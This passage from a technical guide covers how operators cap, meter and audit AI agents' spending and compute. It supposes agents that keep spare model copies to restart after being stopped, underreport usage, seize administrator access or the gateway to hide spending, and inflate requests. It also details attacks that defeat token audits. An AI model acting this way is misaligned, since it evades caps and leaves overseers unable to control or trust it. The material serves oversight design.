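Most of these objections matter less for an operator with twenty agents than for a central bank with millions of coin holders, because the operator opens the accounts and knows which unit each belongs to. If a unit can open accounts itself, the operator loses that advantage, and S(t) has to cover balances that the operator may not know about.

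The Bank's replacement, a ceiling on the total, protects bank lending because only the total matters for that purpose, whoever owns the coins. An operator who worries about accumulation also needs a cap on each unit.

The Bank also rejected limits on transactions because they do not stop someone from repeating a transaction. A cap of $50 per payment, on its own, allows a thousand payments of $50. The Bank also decided against waiting for a problem to appear before imposing holding limits, because adding them to existing systems would be difficult and slow for issuers. An operator should likewise add the sweep before a unit starts to earn, even if it looks unnecessary while the balance is zero.

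### What it means to hold compute

Unlike money, computing time mostly cannot be saved for later. When the firm's research group buys tokens through a gateway, it uses them as soon as the model provider supplies them. This leaves no balance for a holding limit to cap, so the operator has to rely on a spending-rate limit and a cumulative budget. A unit can still hold compute in several other forms.

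An agent's simplest holding of compute is the set of machines it has running. A limit of eight processors at once is a holding limit, but it also limits use, because eight processors can supply at most 192 processor-hours in a day. A $500 limit on an account's balance doesn't limit total spending, because the agent can empty and refill the account many times. A limit of 192 processor-hours a day also doesn't limit how many processors the agent runs at once, so it could run 192 for one hour or 11,520 for one minute.

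A limit on payments may not cover commitments to pay later, such as contracts for reserved computing capacity. Suppose an agent with a spending limit of $100 a day signs a one-year contract for servers at $100 a day. Every payment is within the limit, but the firm has committed to pay $36,500. A cumulative budget of $2,000 would stop the payments after twenty days and leave the firm owing the other $34,500. The operator can prevent this by counting the full value of the contract against the limit on the day the agent signs it. Circle does something similar with approvals, which let another party take coins from a wallet later. It counts the full amount of each approval against the transfer limit when the agent submits it.

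Prepaid credits with a cloud company behave more like money. A unit could buy $100 of credits a day for twenty days without exceeding its spending limit, then use $2,000 of processor time in an hour. The operator therefore has to cap the balance of credits as well as their use. Cloud companies often don't let customers transfer credits or turn them back into cash, so the operator may be unable to sweep out the excess. In that case, it is safer to refuse any purchase that would take the balance over the cap.

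The money formulas fit stored copies of a model worst. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which costs so little to keep (a few dollars a month) that no sensible spending limit would prevent it. Yet a stored copy could let an agent start again after the operator has stopped it, so the number of copies matters far more than their cost. The operator can set H as a count, such as one copy, and delete any others. This works only for copies in storage that the operator can search.

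The table sets common harms against the limit that most directly reduces each.

| Harm | Limit that reduces it | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| An agent repeats a paid step in a loop | Spending-rate limit (b + rt) | A steady loss at the permitted rate until someone notices |
| A small loss continues for months | Cumulative budget (B) | Spending the whole budget in the first minute |
| One mistaken purchase is very large | Small burst (b) or cap per transaction | Many small purchases, if only a cap per transaction applies |
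| Earnings build up | Holding limit (H) with a sweep | Large sums passing through between sweeps |
| A unit passes other people's money on | Spending-rate limit on all outgoing payments except the sweep | A growing balance |
| A unit suddenly rents many servers | Limit on machines running at once | Long use of the permitted number |
| A unit signs long contracts for capacity | Holding limit or cumulative budget that counts the full contract at signing | Contracts that the operator doesn't know about |
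| A unit keeps spare copies of a model | Limit on the number of copies | Copies outside the operator's own storage |

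## Setting the numbers and dividing a total among many agents

To set a cap, an operator can record normal runs whose results someone has checked, find the level of use that nearly all of them stayed below, and add a margin. The operator then works out how much a faulty agent could lose under that cap and whether that loss is acceptable.

### How much normal use varies

Operators need to measure what agents use because neither people nor the agents predict it well. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, had agents based on eight models attempt 500 real software problems, four times each. When the same model repeated the same problem, the run that used the most tokens typically used about twice as many as the run that used the fewest, and in extreme cases up to 30 times as many. Experts' estimates of how long a human developer would need for each problem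 predicted token use only weakly. Of the problems estimated at under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average problem estimated at over an hour. The models' predictions of their own token use correlated with actual use at 0.39 at best, where 1 would be perfect, and were too low for every model.

A short trial run helps in setting a token cap. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports that one trial run costing eleven cents predicted an agent's token use on the same task, under other wordings and settings, with a typical error of 36%. The typical error without any measurement was 161%. Cutting a full specification down to a plain description raised token use by 29.7%, so a cap based on carefully written tasks may be too low for hastily written ones.

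The average is a poor basis for a cap, because a large share of normal runs exceed it. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) suggests comparing the median cost for each type of task with the 95th percentile, which 95% of runs stay at or below. If the median run uses 60,000 tokens and the 95th percentile is 180,000, a cap of twice the median, or 120,000 tokens, would stop more than 5% of normal runs.

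An operator has little reason to expect better results from raising a cap. Bai and colleagues found that success improved slightly from the cheapest run to the next cheapest and then levelled off. In the expensive runs, agents often opened and edited the same files again and again. Still, a cap stops some runs that would have succeeded.

### Calibrating on a small number of runs

With only a few dozen recorded runs, the 95th percentile depends on two or three of them. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) adds a calibration step to deal with this. The system protects agents from outsiders who feed them material that makes them waste tokens. It divides each task into steps and gives each step a single token budget, which doesn't refill if the agent retries.

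Before each request to a model, the system sets aside the most that the request could use, and afterwards it returns what was left over. A step therefore needs a larger budget than it ends up using. Suppose a step makes three requests, which use 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens, and each could have used up to 10,000. The step uses a total of 9,000 tokens, but with a budget of 9,000 the system would block even the first request, which needs 10,000 free. Before the third request, the step has used 5,000 tokens and needs another 10,000 free, so its budget must be at least 15,000.

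The system finds the largest need of this kind in each recorded task and takes the 95th percentile across tasks as its baseline. It then tests how far such a baseline falls short. It splits the tasks into five groups and compares each task with a baseline computed from the other four groups. The difference is the task's score, which is positive if the task needed more than the baseline. With n tasks, the system sorts the scores from lowest to highest and picks the one at position

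⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. The miscoverage α is roughly the share of future tasks that the operator will allow to exceed the budget. The system adds the chosen score to a baseline computed from all the tasks, and then adds a margin of 2%. If the step's first request alone could cost more than the calibrated figure, the system applies the margin to that cost instead.

With 50 tasks and α = 0.1, the formula gives 51 × 0.9 = 45.9, so the system uses the 46th score. With α = 0.01 it gives 50.49, which rounds up to 51, but there are only 50 scores. An operator who wants α = 0.01 needs at least 99 recorded tasks.

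The formula uses n + 1 because the next task also has a score. If that task is like the recorded ones, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 51 positions below, between and above the 50 recorded scores. In 46 of those positions, or about 90%, it does not exceed the 46th score.

However, Chen, Lyu and colleagues warn that their version guarantees no such coverage. This is presumably partly because they recompute the baseline after scoring the tasks, so the scores are no longer based on exactly the baseline the system uses. Future tasks may also differ from recorded ones. The researchers calibrated separately for each model and kind of work, so an operator who changes either should record new runs.

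The researchers give an infinite score to any task that the agent failed to complete, because nobody knows how much it would have needed. Leaving these tasks out would understate how much the work needs. But if the chosen position falls on an infinite score, the method gives no number. At their setting of α = 0.05, the 210 telecom tasks could include up to nine failures, while a single failure among the 23 airline tasks would have made calibration impossible. The smallest set had only three tasks, and the formula requires a fourth score, so the paper's own rule makes calibration unavailable for that set, although the paper reports results for it.

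Whoever checks the recorded runs should look at what the agents spent tokens on as well as whether they finished the job. If several runs included unwanted side projects, a cap based on those runs would leave room for more side projects.

### Checking the number against the largest acceptable loss

Suppose the laboratory-supplies firm records 50 supplier comparisons by its research group. The 46th, counting up from the one that used the fewest tokens, used 180,000, and the firm adds a 20% margin to get a cap of 216,000 tokens per run. At $5 per million tokens, a run costs at most $1.08. If the group starts 200 runs a day and the firm takes three days to notice a fault, it could lose 600 × $1.08 = $648.

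If the firm can accept a loss of only $500, it could lower the cap to about 166,000 tokens, but that would have stopped at least five of the 50 recorded runs. Finding faults within two days would do less harm, because the faulty runs would then cost at most $432.

The firm could also cap the whole group's daily use, based on records of daily totals. Large and small runs partly offset each other over a day, so a normal day might use 15 million tokens, although 200 runs at the full cap would use 43.2 million. A limit of 20 million tokens in any 24 hours would reduce the possible loss over three days to $300 without stopping any single run early.

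### Splitting a budget without creating more of it

When several agents share a budget, the operator also has to decide how much each gets. Ye and Tan propose a framework for this called Agent Contracts. A contract sets a separate limit for each resource, such as 100,000 tokens, 50 calls to outside services, 10 rounds of work and $5 of external costs. The agent has to stop when it reaches any one of these limits.

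The framework's main rule is conservation. If an agent or coordinator has a budget B of some resource and gives b₁, b₂ and so on to the agents below it, then

b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≤ B

and the same must hold for every other resource. The rule also applies further down, when those agents hand work to helpers of their own.

Suppose eight agents share 1,000,000 tokens. Ye and Tan suggest holding back a reserve of 10–15% for coordination and unexpected needs. With a 12% reserve, the operator keeps 120,000 tokens and hands out 880,000. An equal division gives each agent 110,000, which makes sense if nobody knows whose task is hardest. A proportional division sets each agent's share by how demanding its task seems. If one task looks three times as demanding as each of the other seven, that agent gets 264,000 tokens and the others get 88,000 each.

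In a negotiated division, each agent requests an amount and a coordinator decides how much to grant, up to a limit on what any one agent can get. Models are poor at predicting how much they will need, so an honest agent will probably ask for too little, while an agent that wants spare resources has a reason to ask for too much. Recorded usage from similar tasks is a better guide than either request.

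When an agent finishes, its unused tokens return to the shared pool. If three of the eight agents finish after using 70,000 tokens each, they return 40,000 each. The coordinator then has 240,000 tokens, including the reserve, to give to agents that are running short without raising the total above 1,000,000.

Under this rule, an agent also can't gain tokens by starting copies of itself. If an agent with 110,000 tokens starts fifty helpers, it can give them at most 2,200 each, which would leave none for itself.

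### What the experiments with Agent Contracts found

Ye and Tan ran four experiments using small models from Google's Gemini 2.5 family. In the largest, one agent wrote code for 70 programming problems, and another tested it and either approved it or asked for changes. Each pair attempted every problem twice. In the contracted version, they had 50,000 tokens and three rounds and could see how much remained. In the other version, they had no token limit and up to six rounds.

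Average token use fell by 90%, from 34,606 to 3,461, a difference that chance alone would very rarely produce (p = 0.0007). It fell more on medium problems (92%) than on easy ones (76%). The variance in use between runs was 525 times lower.

The 50,000-token cap can't have caused this saving. A single run that reached the cap would have pushed the variance to about 30 million, but the reported variance is 10.1 million, so no contracted run came close to the cap. The saving must come from the lower limit on rounds, from telling the agents about their budget, or from both, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

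The agents solved 37 of 70 problems (52.9%) with a contract and 42 (60.0%) without one. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.13), but contracts may still affect success. A rough calculation from the p-value suggests that the success rate with a contract could plausibly be anywhere from 16 percentage points lower to 2 points higher. An operator who would mind losing one in ten solved problems would therefore need to test a contract on more than 70 problems.

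The second experiment covered 50 research topics. For each one, three agents searched, analysed and wrote a report, with a shared budget of up to 100,000 tokens. The sub-budgets never added up to more than the total, but any correct program would achieve this, because it checks the sum before it hands out the budgets.

In one of 50 runs, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the enforcement layer stopped it. The framework counts a request's tokens only after the model has answered, so one large request can take an agent past its limit. If all eight agents in the earlier example went over by 16,000 tokens each, they would use 128,000 extra, slightly more than the whole reserve. With only 50 runs, the true overrun rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about one in ten.

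The variance in quality was 26.7 times lower for reports produced with a contract than for those produced without one, but only 1.4 times lower after excluding one disastrous run without a contract.

In the third experiment, agents attempted 50 logic puzzles at each of three settings. They solved 70% with 30 seconds and no extended reasoning, 76% with 60 seconds and a little reasoning, and 86% with 90 seconds and a moderate amount. The difference between the lowest and highest results is eight puzzles, which is borderline significant (p ≈ 0.05). At the 30-second setting, 26% of attempts ran out of time, so a time cap too tight for the work may account for most of the failures there.

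The last experiment had 24 scenarios in which an agent wrote messages about an urgent crisis. Contracts reduced token use by 23% (p = 0.005), with no significant difference in quality (p = 0.32). One agent without a contract got stuck evaluating its own drafts and never submitted anything, while its counterpart with a contract finished.

These samples are large enough to show that contracts reduced token use, at least for the models and tasks tested, but too small to show whether the success rate falls by a few points. They also provide almost no evidence about rare and expensive failures, which are the main reason to set a cap. A fault that occurs once in a thousand runs would probably not appear in any of the four experiments.

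### Promising more than the total

Separate caps add up, so a thousand agents capped at $200 a day each can together spend $200,000 a day unless the operator also caps the total. Commercial services often set caps at both levels. Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes a monthly spending limit for a whole customer organisation, and the organisation can also set limits for each of its workspaces.

A total is *overcommitted* when the operator sets it below the sum of the separate caps. This is common in computing because units rarely all need their full allowance at once. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines, allows it, and resources then go to whoever asks first. Kubernetes' *Resource Quotas* gives an example without overcommitment, in which a cluster has 32 gigabytes of memory and 16 processor cores. One team may use 20 gigabytes and 10 cores, another may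 use 10 gigabytes and 4 cores, and the remaining 2 gigabytes and 2 cores are held in reserve.

First come, first served works badly when agents are faulty, because an agent stuck in a loop keeps requesting more. Suppose the thousand agents normally spend $20 a day each, or $20,000 in all, and the operator sets a hard limit of $50,000 on the total. If a bad update makes 167 agents spend their full $200 early in the day, they use $33,400. The other 833 need $16,660, so the total runs out before the last of them have finished. The operator loses no more than $50,000, but some agents that were working properly have to stop.

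Strict conservation avoids this by giving each agent no more than $50. An agent that needs $150 on a busy day then has to stop or ask for more, even though the operator has spent far less than the total. A compromise is to guarantee each agent $30 and let all of them draw on the remaining $20,000. A faulty group could take all of the $20,000, but every other agent could still spend its $30, which is $10 more than it normally needs.

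### Dividing several resources at once

Dividing resources equally is wasteful when agents need them in different proportions. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) presents the best-known alternative, a method of the same name developed for shared computer clusters. An agent's dominant resource is the one it has the largest share of. If a cluster has 10 processors and 4 gigabytes of memory, an agent with 2 processors and 1 gigabyte has 20% of the processors and 25% of the memory, so memory is its dominant resource and its dominant share is 25%. The method tries to make the agents' dominant shares equal.

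Ghodsi and colleagues give an example with 9 processors and 18 gigabytes of memory. Each of user A's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 gigabytes, and each of user B's needs 3 processors and 1 gigabyte. The scheduler always starts the next task for the user with the smaller dominant share. A ends up running three tasks, which use 3 processors and 12 gigabytes, and B runs two, which use 6 processors and 2 gigabytes. A has two thirds of the memory and B has two thirds of the processors. If each had received half of everything, A could have run only two tasks and B only one.

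The method is also *strategy-proof*, meaning that users can't get more by misstating what their tasks need. Ghodsi and colleagues mention real cases where users gamed other rules. In one, a search company gave dedicated machines to users who kept them busy, so some users ran pointless loops to qualify. An agent that wants more processors could do the same.

*No justified complaints* (2011) criticizes the method for counting resources that nobody is short of. In its example, two users each get 40% of one resource and 8% of another, while a third gets 20% of the first and 40% of the second. Nearly half of the second resource is idle, so the third user's large share of it harms nobody. But because of that share, the method gives the third user only half as much of the scarce first resource as it gives each of the others.

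A bigger problem for an operator setting caps is that the method divides whatever is available without limiting what one agent can have. An agent alone on the cluster at night can take as much as it can use. The method also works better for processors and memory, which become free again when a task ends, than for money or tokens, which are used up. Because it gives each user a share, the operator has to count all of a unit's copies as one user.

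## Measuring use without relying on the agents' own reports

The agents' own reports are the weakest source of usage data. An agent may leave out the retries of a failed request, and one trying to get more than its cap allows has a reason to underreport. Chen, Lyu and colleagues, whose token budgets appear in the calibration example, instead count both input and output at the gateway through which agents reach models and tools. The platform keeps the credentials for those models and tools out of the agents' reach, so the agents can't bypass the gateway.

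Most resources leave traces in several places, and different people could falsify each record.

| Who measures | What they can see | Who could misreport, and why |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Its own requests and purchases | The agent, by mistake or to keep spending |
| The host machine | Processor time, memory, storage, running copies | Anyone with administrator access, including an agent that has gained it, to hide work |
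| The gateway | Every request that passes through it | Anyone who can edit its log; it also misses requests that go around it |
| The model provider | All tokens, including ones the customer never sees | The provider, which earns more from a higher count |
| The bank or card issuer | Payments and balances | The bank has little reason to, but a seller can mislabel what it sold |
| The electricity meter | Energy used by a whole machine or building | A hosting company, to charge for more power or to hide machines |

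If a record overstates use, the unit reaches its cap early and the operator may overpay, but if it understates use, the unit can exceed its cap unnoticed. A provider that bills by the token gains from overcounting, and an agent that controls its host gains from undercounting. An operator worried about accumulation therefore takes a greater risk by trusting the host's log than by trusting the provider's record.

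An electricity meter is useful to operators who own their machines, because an agent can't edit it. Suppose a server has eight processors that each draw 700 watts when busy and 100 watts when idle. According to the server's log, all eight were busy for 6 of the past 24 hours, so they should have used 48 kilowatt-hours over the whole day. If the meter shows 100, the processors worked almost 11 hours longer than the log shows. But the meter can't show which processor used the extra electricity, and its reading may barely change if an agent diverts busy processors from training to mining cryptocurrency.

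### Comparing three records

Reconciling records means comparing accounts of the same activity and explaining the differences. Suppose the laboratory-supplies firm compares three records of its research group's use on one day. The gateway counted 15 million tokens. The model provider reports 19.5 million, including 4.2 million tokens of hidden reasoning that never passed through the gateway. At $5 per million, the provider charges $97.50. The firm's card statement shows $140 in payments to that provider.

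Subtracting the hidden reasoning tokens leaves a difference of 300,000 tokens, or $1.50, between the gateway's count and the provider's. That could come from requests around midnight that the two records assign to different days. The extra $42.50 on the card is more worrying because somebody may have opened a second account with the same provider and paid for it with the firm's card. Neither the gateway nor the first account would show this.

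If the provider's count is far above the gateway's, someone may be using a stolen access key to bypass the gateway, or the provider may be overcounting. If the gateway's count is higher, the provider's records may be late, or the gateway may be counting failed requests that the provider doesn't charge for. The firm can record the differences over a few weeks of normal use, then investigate any later ones that are unusually large. Even when all three records agree, they may miss some spending, since a purchase with cryptocurrency would appear in none of them.

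The records must also be independent. Khan notes that customer-side tools that track spending rely on the usage figure the provider returns. If a gateway copies this figure into its log, the log will always match the provider's figure, so the gateway should also count the text it can see. Khan adds that when a customer cancels a response midway, the provider may never send the final usage figure. The gateway can then record the most the request could have cost and correct it later.

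A bill can be wrong even if every receipt on it is genuine and the total is added correctly. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did My Tokens Go?*, consider a broker that passes requests from a customer to model providers. Suppose two calls cost $1 and $3. If the broker lists the $3 receipt twice and leaves out the $1 receipt, the bill is $6 instead of $4. To catch this, the customer has to match each call to exactly one receipt.

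A provider's usage and cost reports don't always cover the same activity. Anthropic's *Usage and Cost API* warns that usage and cost figures can't be reconciled for companies on the Enterprise plan. The usage figures leave out products such as Claude Code in the terminal, while the cost figures include usage-based charges for them. Anthropic's *Get started with the Claude Enterprise Analytics API* adds that values can change for up to 30 days as late records arrive. An operator therefore needs a rough comparison every day to catch large problems and an exact one a month later.

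### How long the meter lags behind

A slow meter lets a unit keep spending after it has reached its cap. The overshoot is the spending rate multiplied by the lag. A fleet that spends $40 a minute overshoots by $400 if the meter lags ten minutes and by $19,200 if it lags eight hours.

To stay within a cap of $5,000 with a ten-minute lag, the operator has to stop the fleet when the meter shows $4,600. With an eight-hour lag, no stopping point works, because the fleet can spend almost four times the cap before the first dollar appears. (A gateway avoids this wait if it sets aside the highest possible cost before each request.)

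Cloud companies' general billing systems are slow. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, updates its budget tool up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart. An agent spending $40 a minute would spend $28,800 in 12 hours, and more could build up unseen because there is also a delay before AWS can bill for a resource. Customers can have the tool automatically block new resources at a threshold, but that block depends on the same late figures.

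Google Cloud introduced faster caps for a few services, including its Gemini models, as a preview in July 2026, according to its *Cloud Billing release notes*. The caps mostly use quick estimates at list price, because actual costs usually appear within a day but sometimes take longer. Google Cloud advises customers in *Manage spend cap budgets* to set the cap slightly below their real limit, since they still pay for any overshoot. Requests already under way when the cap is reached still finish, and storage and other persistent resources keep costing money. Stephen and Babar (2026), in *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*, put the delay for a similar cap in Google's AI Studio at about ten minutes.

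Anthropic's usage and cost data for ordinary API customers typically appear within five minutes, during which the fleet would spend $200. The Enterprise analytics data refresh every four hours and may take up to 24 hours to appear, by which time the fleet could have spent $57,600. OpenAI's *Spend limits* describes enforcement as "not instantaneous" and notes that spending may slightly exceed the limit, but gives no figure for the delay.

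Besides these normal delays, meters sometimes break down. Anthropic's *Outage in Usage Reporting* (2026) records that the company began investigating a fault in its usage reporting on March 3, 2026, and was still investigating more than eight hours later. Harness' *GCP Billing Delay* (2026) quotes Google on a delay in exporting billing data, which Google fixed four days after the problem was reported. During such an outage, a runaway fleet can look as if it has stopped spending. A cautious operator would assume the fleet was spending at the highest possible rate while data was missing, and stop it once that assumed spending reached the cap.

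### Making later changes to a log visible

Anyone who can edit a usage log can hide spending. *Hash functions* can make such edits detectable. A hash function turns a record of any length into a short number called its hash. The same record always gives the same hash, and for the functions in common use, nobody knows a practical way to find two records with the same hash.

In a *hash chain*, each hash also depends on the one before it. If e₁, e₂ and e₃ are the first three entries and H is the hash function, then

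h₁ = H(e₁), h₂ = H(h₁, e₂), h₃ = H(h₂, e₃)

Suppose e₂ records a $900 purchase and someone changes it to $90. The entry no longer matches h₂. The culprit can recompute h₂, but then h₃ no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log. Someone with full control of the log can recompute all the affected hashes and produce a chain with no visible fault. The change is then detectable only if somebody else has kept a copy of the old h₃.

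A chain is slow to check, because confirming an early entry against the latest hash means going through every later entry. A *Merkle tree* solves this by hashing entries in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until a single hash remains, called the root. With four entries:

h₁₂ = H(H(e₁), H(e₂)), h₃₄ = H(H(e₃), H(e₄)), root = H(h₁₂, h₃₄)

To show that e₃ is in the log, the firm hands over e₃, H(e₄) and h₁₂. The auditor computes H(e₃), then h₃₄, then the root, and compares the result with the known root. For a log with 1,048,576 entries, the firm hands over only 20 hashes with the entry. Du and colleagues' prototype took less than a millisecond per customer request to compute one root.

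Outside witnesses need to hold the copies. For example, the firm could send the root and the number of entries to its accountant and its insurer every hour. If someone later changes or deletes an old entry, the log will no longer match the roots that the witnesses hold. The witnesses also have to compare the roots they receive, because otherwise the firm could show each of them a different log. Entries made since the last root was sent remain easy to alter. If roots are sent hourly and the fleet spends $40 a minute, those entries could cover up to $2,400 of spending.

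None of this shows that an entry was true when somebody wrote it. If the gateway recorded the $900 purchase as $90, the tree will preserve the false figure. It also can't reveal a purchase that nobody recorded.

### Tokens that customers pay for but can't count

Many models reason in text that the provider hides or shows only in summary, but the customer still pays for it. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) gives an example of a request with 2,624 hidden reasoning tokens, which OpenAI bills as output. At $10 per million tokens, they cost about 2.6 cents. If a provider deliberately overstated the count by half, the customer would pay an extra 1.3 cents, or about $1,300 over 100,000 such requests.

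Hidden tokens also make it harder to cap a request in advance. Khan warns that the usual limit on output tokens may not cover them, so the customer can't work out the maximum cost from that limit. For models that use hidden tokens, Khan treats a customer-side cap as a backup to the provider's own controls on reasoning.

The token count of visible text can also be disputed, because the same text can be split into tokens in different ways. "Unbelievable" might be one token, or two: "un" and "believable". *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) examines the incentives this creates. Charging by the character would remove the ambiguity for visible text, since both sides can count characters.

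Researchers have proposed several ways to audit counts of hidden reasoning tokens. In CoIn, which Sun, Wang and colleagues published in 2025, the provider divides its hidden reasoning into blocks of 256 tokens and commits to them with a Merkle tree. An auditor samples some blocks and uses trained models to score how well the tokens fit their block and the block fits the answer.

Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Token Inflation*, tested CoIn by acting as a dishonest provider. They padded the reasoning with random copies of its own blocks, which inflated the token count by 550% on average without detection. An auditor could check for identical blocks and reject them, but adding a few tokens to each copy got past that check and still allowed inflation of 537%. Without the check, copying the whole reasoning repeatedly allowed inflation of 1,469%, which turns an honest bill of $100 into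 $1,569. The Merkle tree didn't help, because it only prevents the provider from changing blocks after committing to them, and the provider had already added the copies by then.

A method called PALACE predicts the length of a model's hidden reasoning from the question and the answer, then flags bills that are far from the prediction. The provider can influence the prediction because it writes the answer. Hoque and colleagues raised predictions by 30% just by having another model rewrite answers at greater length. The provider also supplies PALACE's training data. When the researchers planted a trigger phrase in about 5% of the training examples, predictions for answers containing that phrase rose by 247% on average.

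The third method, by Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez Rodriguez, assumes that the customer can see the reasoning text. The auditor keeps a score that starts at 1. For each request, the auditor estimates the token count and multiplies the score by a factor above 1 if the provider reported more than the estimate, or below 1 if it reported less. If the score passes 20, the auditor flags the provider. In theory, an honest provider has at most a 5% chance of ever being flagged.

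Because the score is calculated by multiplication, a dishonest provider can hide a large over-report among small under-reports. If one over-report multiplies the score by 5 and nine under-reports multiply it by 0.83 each, a score of 1 falls to about 0.93, even though the over-report is much larger than the under-reports combined. Hoque and colleagues added 10,000 tokens to every tenth request and subtracted 41 from each of the others. Over 1,000 requests, this inflated the total by 50.85% without detection.

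A much simpler check, comparing the reported token count with the number of characters in the text, would probably have caught that attack. The reported figures imply that an honest request averaged about 1,900 tokens, or roughly 7,600 characters of English. With padding, the same request would be reported as 11,900 tokens, more than one per character, which is impossible for ordinary English text. A milder version of the attack, which added 2,000 tokens to every other request, also got past the auditor, and the character check would usually miss it too.

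The experiments show what a dishonest provider could do, but offer no evidence that any provider does it. Inflated counts would also have limited effects on a cap. A cap in dollars still limits what the operator pays, however the provider counts, and an inflated count makes a unit stop too early. The operator gets less for its money and can't reliably tell how much work the agents did.

### Signing each step from request to bill

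TokenProv, by Du and colleagues, collects signed records from everyone who handles a request. When the software that runs the agent passes a call to a broker, both sign a record of it, and the broker and the model provider do the same at the next step. The provider then signs a receipt with the token count and the price. An auditor matches every call that a provider accepted to exactly one receipt and recomputes the bill. If the broker leaves a call off the bill, the provider can send its copy of the record straight to the auditor.

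In tests, TokenProv rejected all 1,600 false bills. A system that only signed each record accepted the first false bill in all 100 series of attacks. A simpler version with two-sided signatures and one-to-one matching also rejected all 1,600, so those two features seem to account for most of the protection against these attacks.

The added processing made customers wait 54 to 66 milliseconds longer per request, which is small compared with the roughly 19 seconds that a request of eight calls took on the smallest model. Each request produced about 140 kilobytes of evidence, so 100,000 requests a day would need about 14 gigabytes of new storage daily.

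Collusion is harder to detect. When the broker and the provider conspired, a record kept by the agent's software revealed this in all 500 trials. But the auditor accepted the bill in all 500 trials when the agent's software and the broker hid a call together, and also when all three parties agreed on a false story. Collusion between the agent's software and the broker matters most for caps. If an agent controls both its own software and the gateway, the auditor may receive no accurate record of the call, and the operator has to look for evidence of the call in bank statements or electricity use.

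The speed tests also relied on the provider's signed count. Du and colleagues separately tested mathematical proofs of the charges. These proofs covered the arithmetic and the links between records, but not whether the model had produced the tokens. They mention another system, IMMACULATE, that uses verifiable computation to check the model's work on a sample of requests.

### Metering inside protected hardware

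Another way to get a trustworthy count is to run the meter in a *trusted execution environment*, or enclave, which is a protected area of a processor. In principle, the machine's owner cannot read or change a program running there.

The auditor approves a metering program and notes its hash. When the program starts, the processor signs a statement containing the hash and a fresh random number from the auditor. The hash shows that the approved program is running, and the random number shows that nobody is replaying an old statement. The program then counts use and signs each receipt with a key that stays inside the enclave. Each receipt must also refer to the meter's previous state. Otherwise the machine's owner could restart the program from an earlier saved state and erase the use recorded since then, an attack known as *rollback*.

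Researchers have built meters of this kind for ordinary cloud programs. S-FaaS measures a program's computing time and memory from inside an enclave, while AccTEE inserts counting instructions into the program.

Metering language models inside an enclave would settle disputes about how to split visible text into tokens, because the meter counts the tokens directly. Hidden reasoning is harder to meter because, as Hoque and colleagues point out, a provider could feed made-up reasoning into the enclave and get a valid receipt for it. To prevent this, the enclave would have to cover the model's computation as well as the counting, or the provider would have to prove the computation mathematically.

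Customers also have to trust the hardware's manufacturer. Security researchers have extracted signing keys from enclaves, and anyone with a stolen key can sign receipts for any count.

There are still few measurements of the overhead that metering adds to language models. In a test on a laptop, Du and colleagues found that keeping the signing key in protected hardware added 0.229 milliseconds per receipt. The counting still ran outside the protected hardware, so the result is weak evidence of a fully protected meter's overhead.

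Language models also run mostly on accelerator chips such as graphics processors, while S-FaaS and AccTEE count work on the central processor. A chip-level meter would have to sit in the accelerator, count its operations or energy use, and sign the total with a key that the chip's owner can't extract. In the 2026 billing research, Du and colleagues ran their models on Nvidia B300 graphics processors but took the token counts from software. Hoque and colleagues discuss protected metering as a possible defence, but they did not build it and leave open how much overhead it would add at scale. Even a perfect chip meter would record only how much work the chip did, so the operator would still need the gateway's log to find out which unit requested it.

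## Placing enforcement outside the agents

A cap works best when it is enforced where the agent can't skip the check or change the limit. James Anderson set out the standard test for this in the *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a 1972 report for the US Air Force. He described a *reference monitor*, a component that determines whether a program may use a resource, and gave three conditions for relying on it. It must check every request, the programs it controls must be unable to change it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Anderson was concerned with access to data, but the same conditions apply to spending.

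### Five places for a limit

| Place | Always invoked? | Protected from change? | Small enough to check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt | No, because nothing checks the spending | No, because the agent interprets it | There is no mechanism to check |
| The agent's own program | Only where the programmer remembered to call it | Not if the agent can edit or run code there | Yes, a counter can be a few lines long |
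| A gateway | Only if agents have no other way to reach models and tools | Yes, if agents can't reach its settings | The central check can be, but a whole gateway rarely is |
| The operating system or cluster | Yes, for work on the machines it manages | Yes, unless the agent has administrator rights | No |
| The provider's account | Yes, for most requests charged to that account | Yes, unless the agent has an administrator's credentials | Customers can't inspect it |

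A limit stated in the prompt can still save money. In Ye and Tan's coding experiment, agents that could see their remaining budget never came close to the cap. But an agent that miscounts or ignores the instruction can keep spending past the limit.

A counter in the agent's own program is easy to write. Khan tested a four-line counter that kept a single agent within its budget in all 30 runs. But such a counter covers only the requests that pass through it, and a coding agent with access to the program can delete it.

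The operating system can limit what an agent does on its own machine. Linux *control groups* let an administrator restrict the memory, processor time and number of processes available to a group of programs. Any process that an agent starts joins the agent's group, so fifty copies of the agent on one machine share one limit. In the terms used for money, the memory setting is a holding limit and the processor setting is a spending-rate limit. Control groups can't cap total processor time, so the operator needs other software to stop an agent after, say, 1,000 processor-hours. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of code, too many for anyone to check completely, although its wide use exposes many faults.

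Kubernetes quotas do a similar job across many machines. The cluster won't start a new workload that would put a namespace, a team's section of the cluster, over its quota. Lowering the quota doesn't stop workloads already running. A new namespace has no quota until an administrator sets one, so an agent with permission to create namespaces can get around the cap. Neither control groups nor Kubernetes quotas count what an agent spends with an outside model provider.

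A gateway can count that spending, give each agent its own limit and cover several providers at once. A limit on the customer's account with a provider is harder to get around, because it applies whichever program sends the request, but it covers only that provider and usually can't separate one agent from another. Anthropic also warns that a spending limit on a customer's default workspace may not count or stop some usage, including sessions of its Managed Agents service. The organisation-wide limit does cover them.

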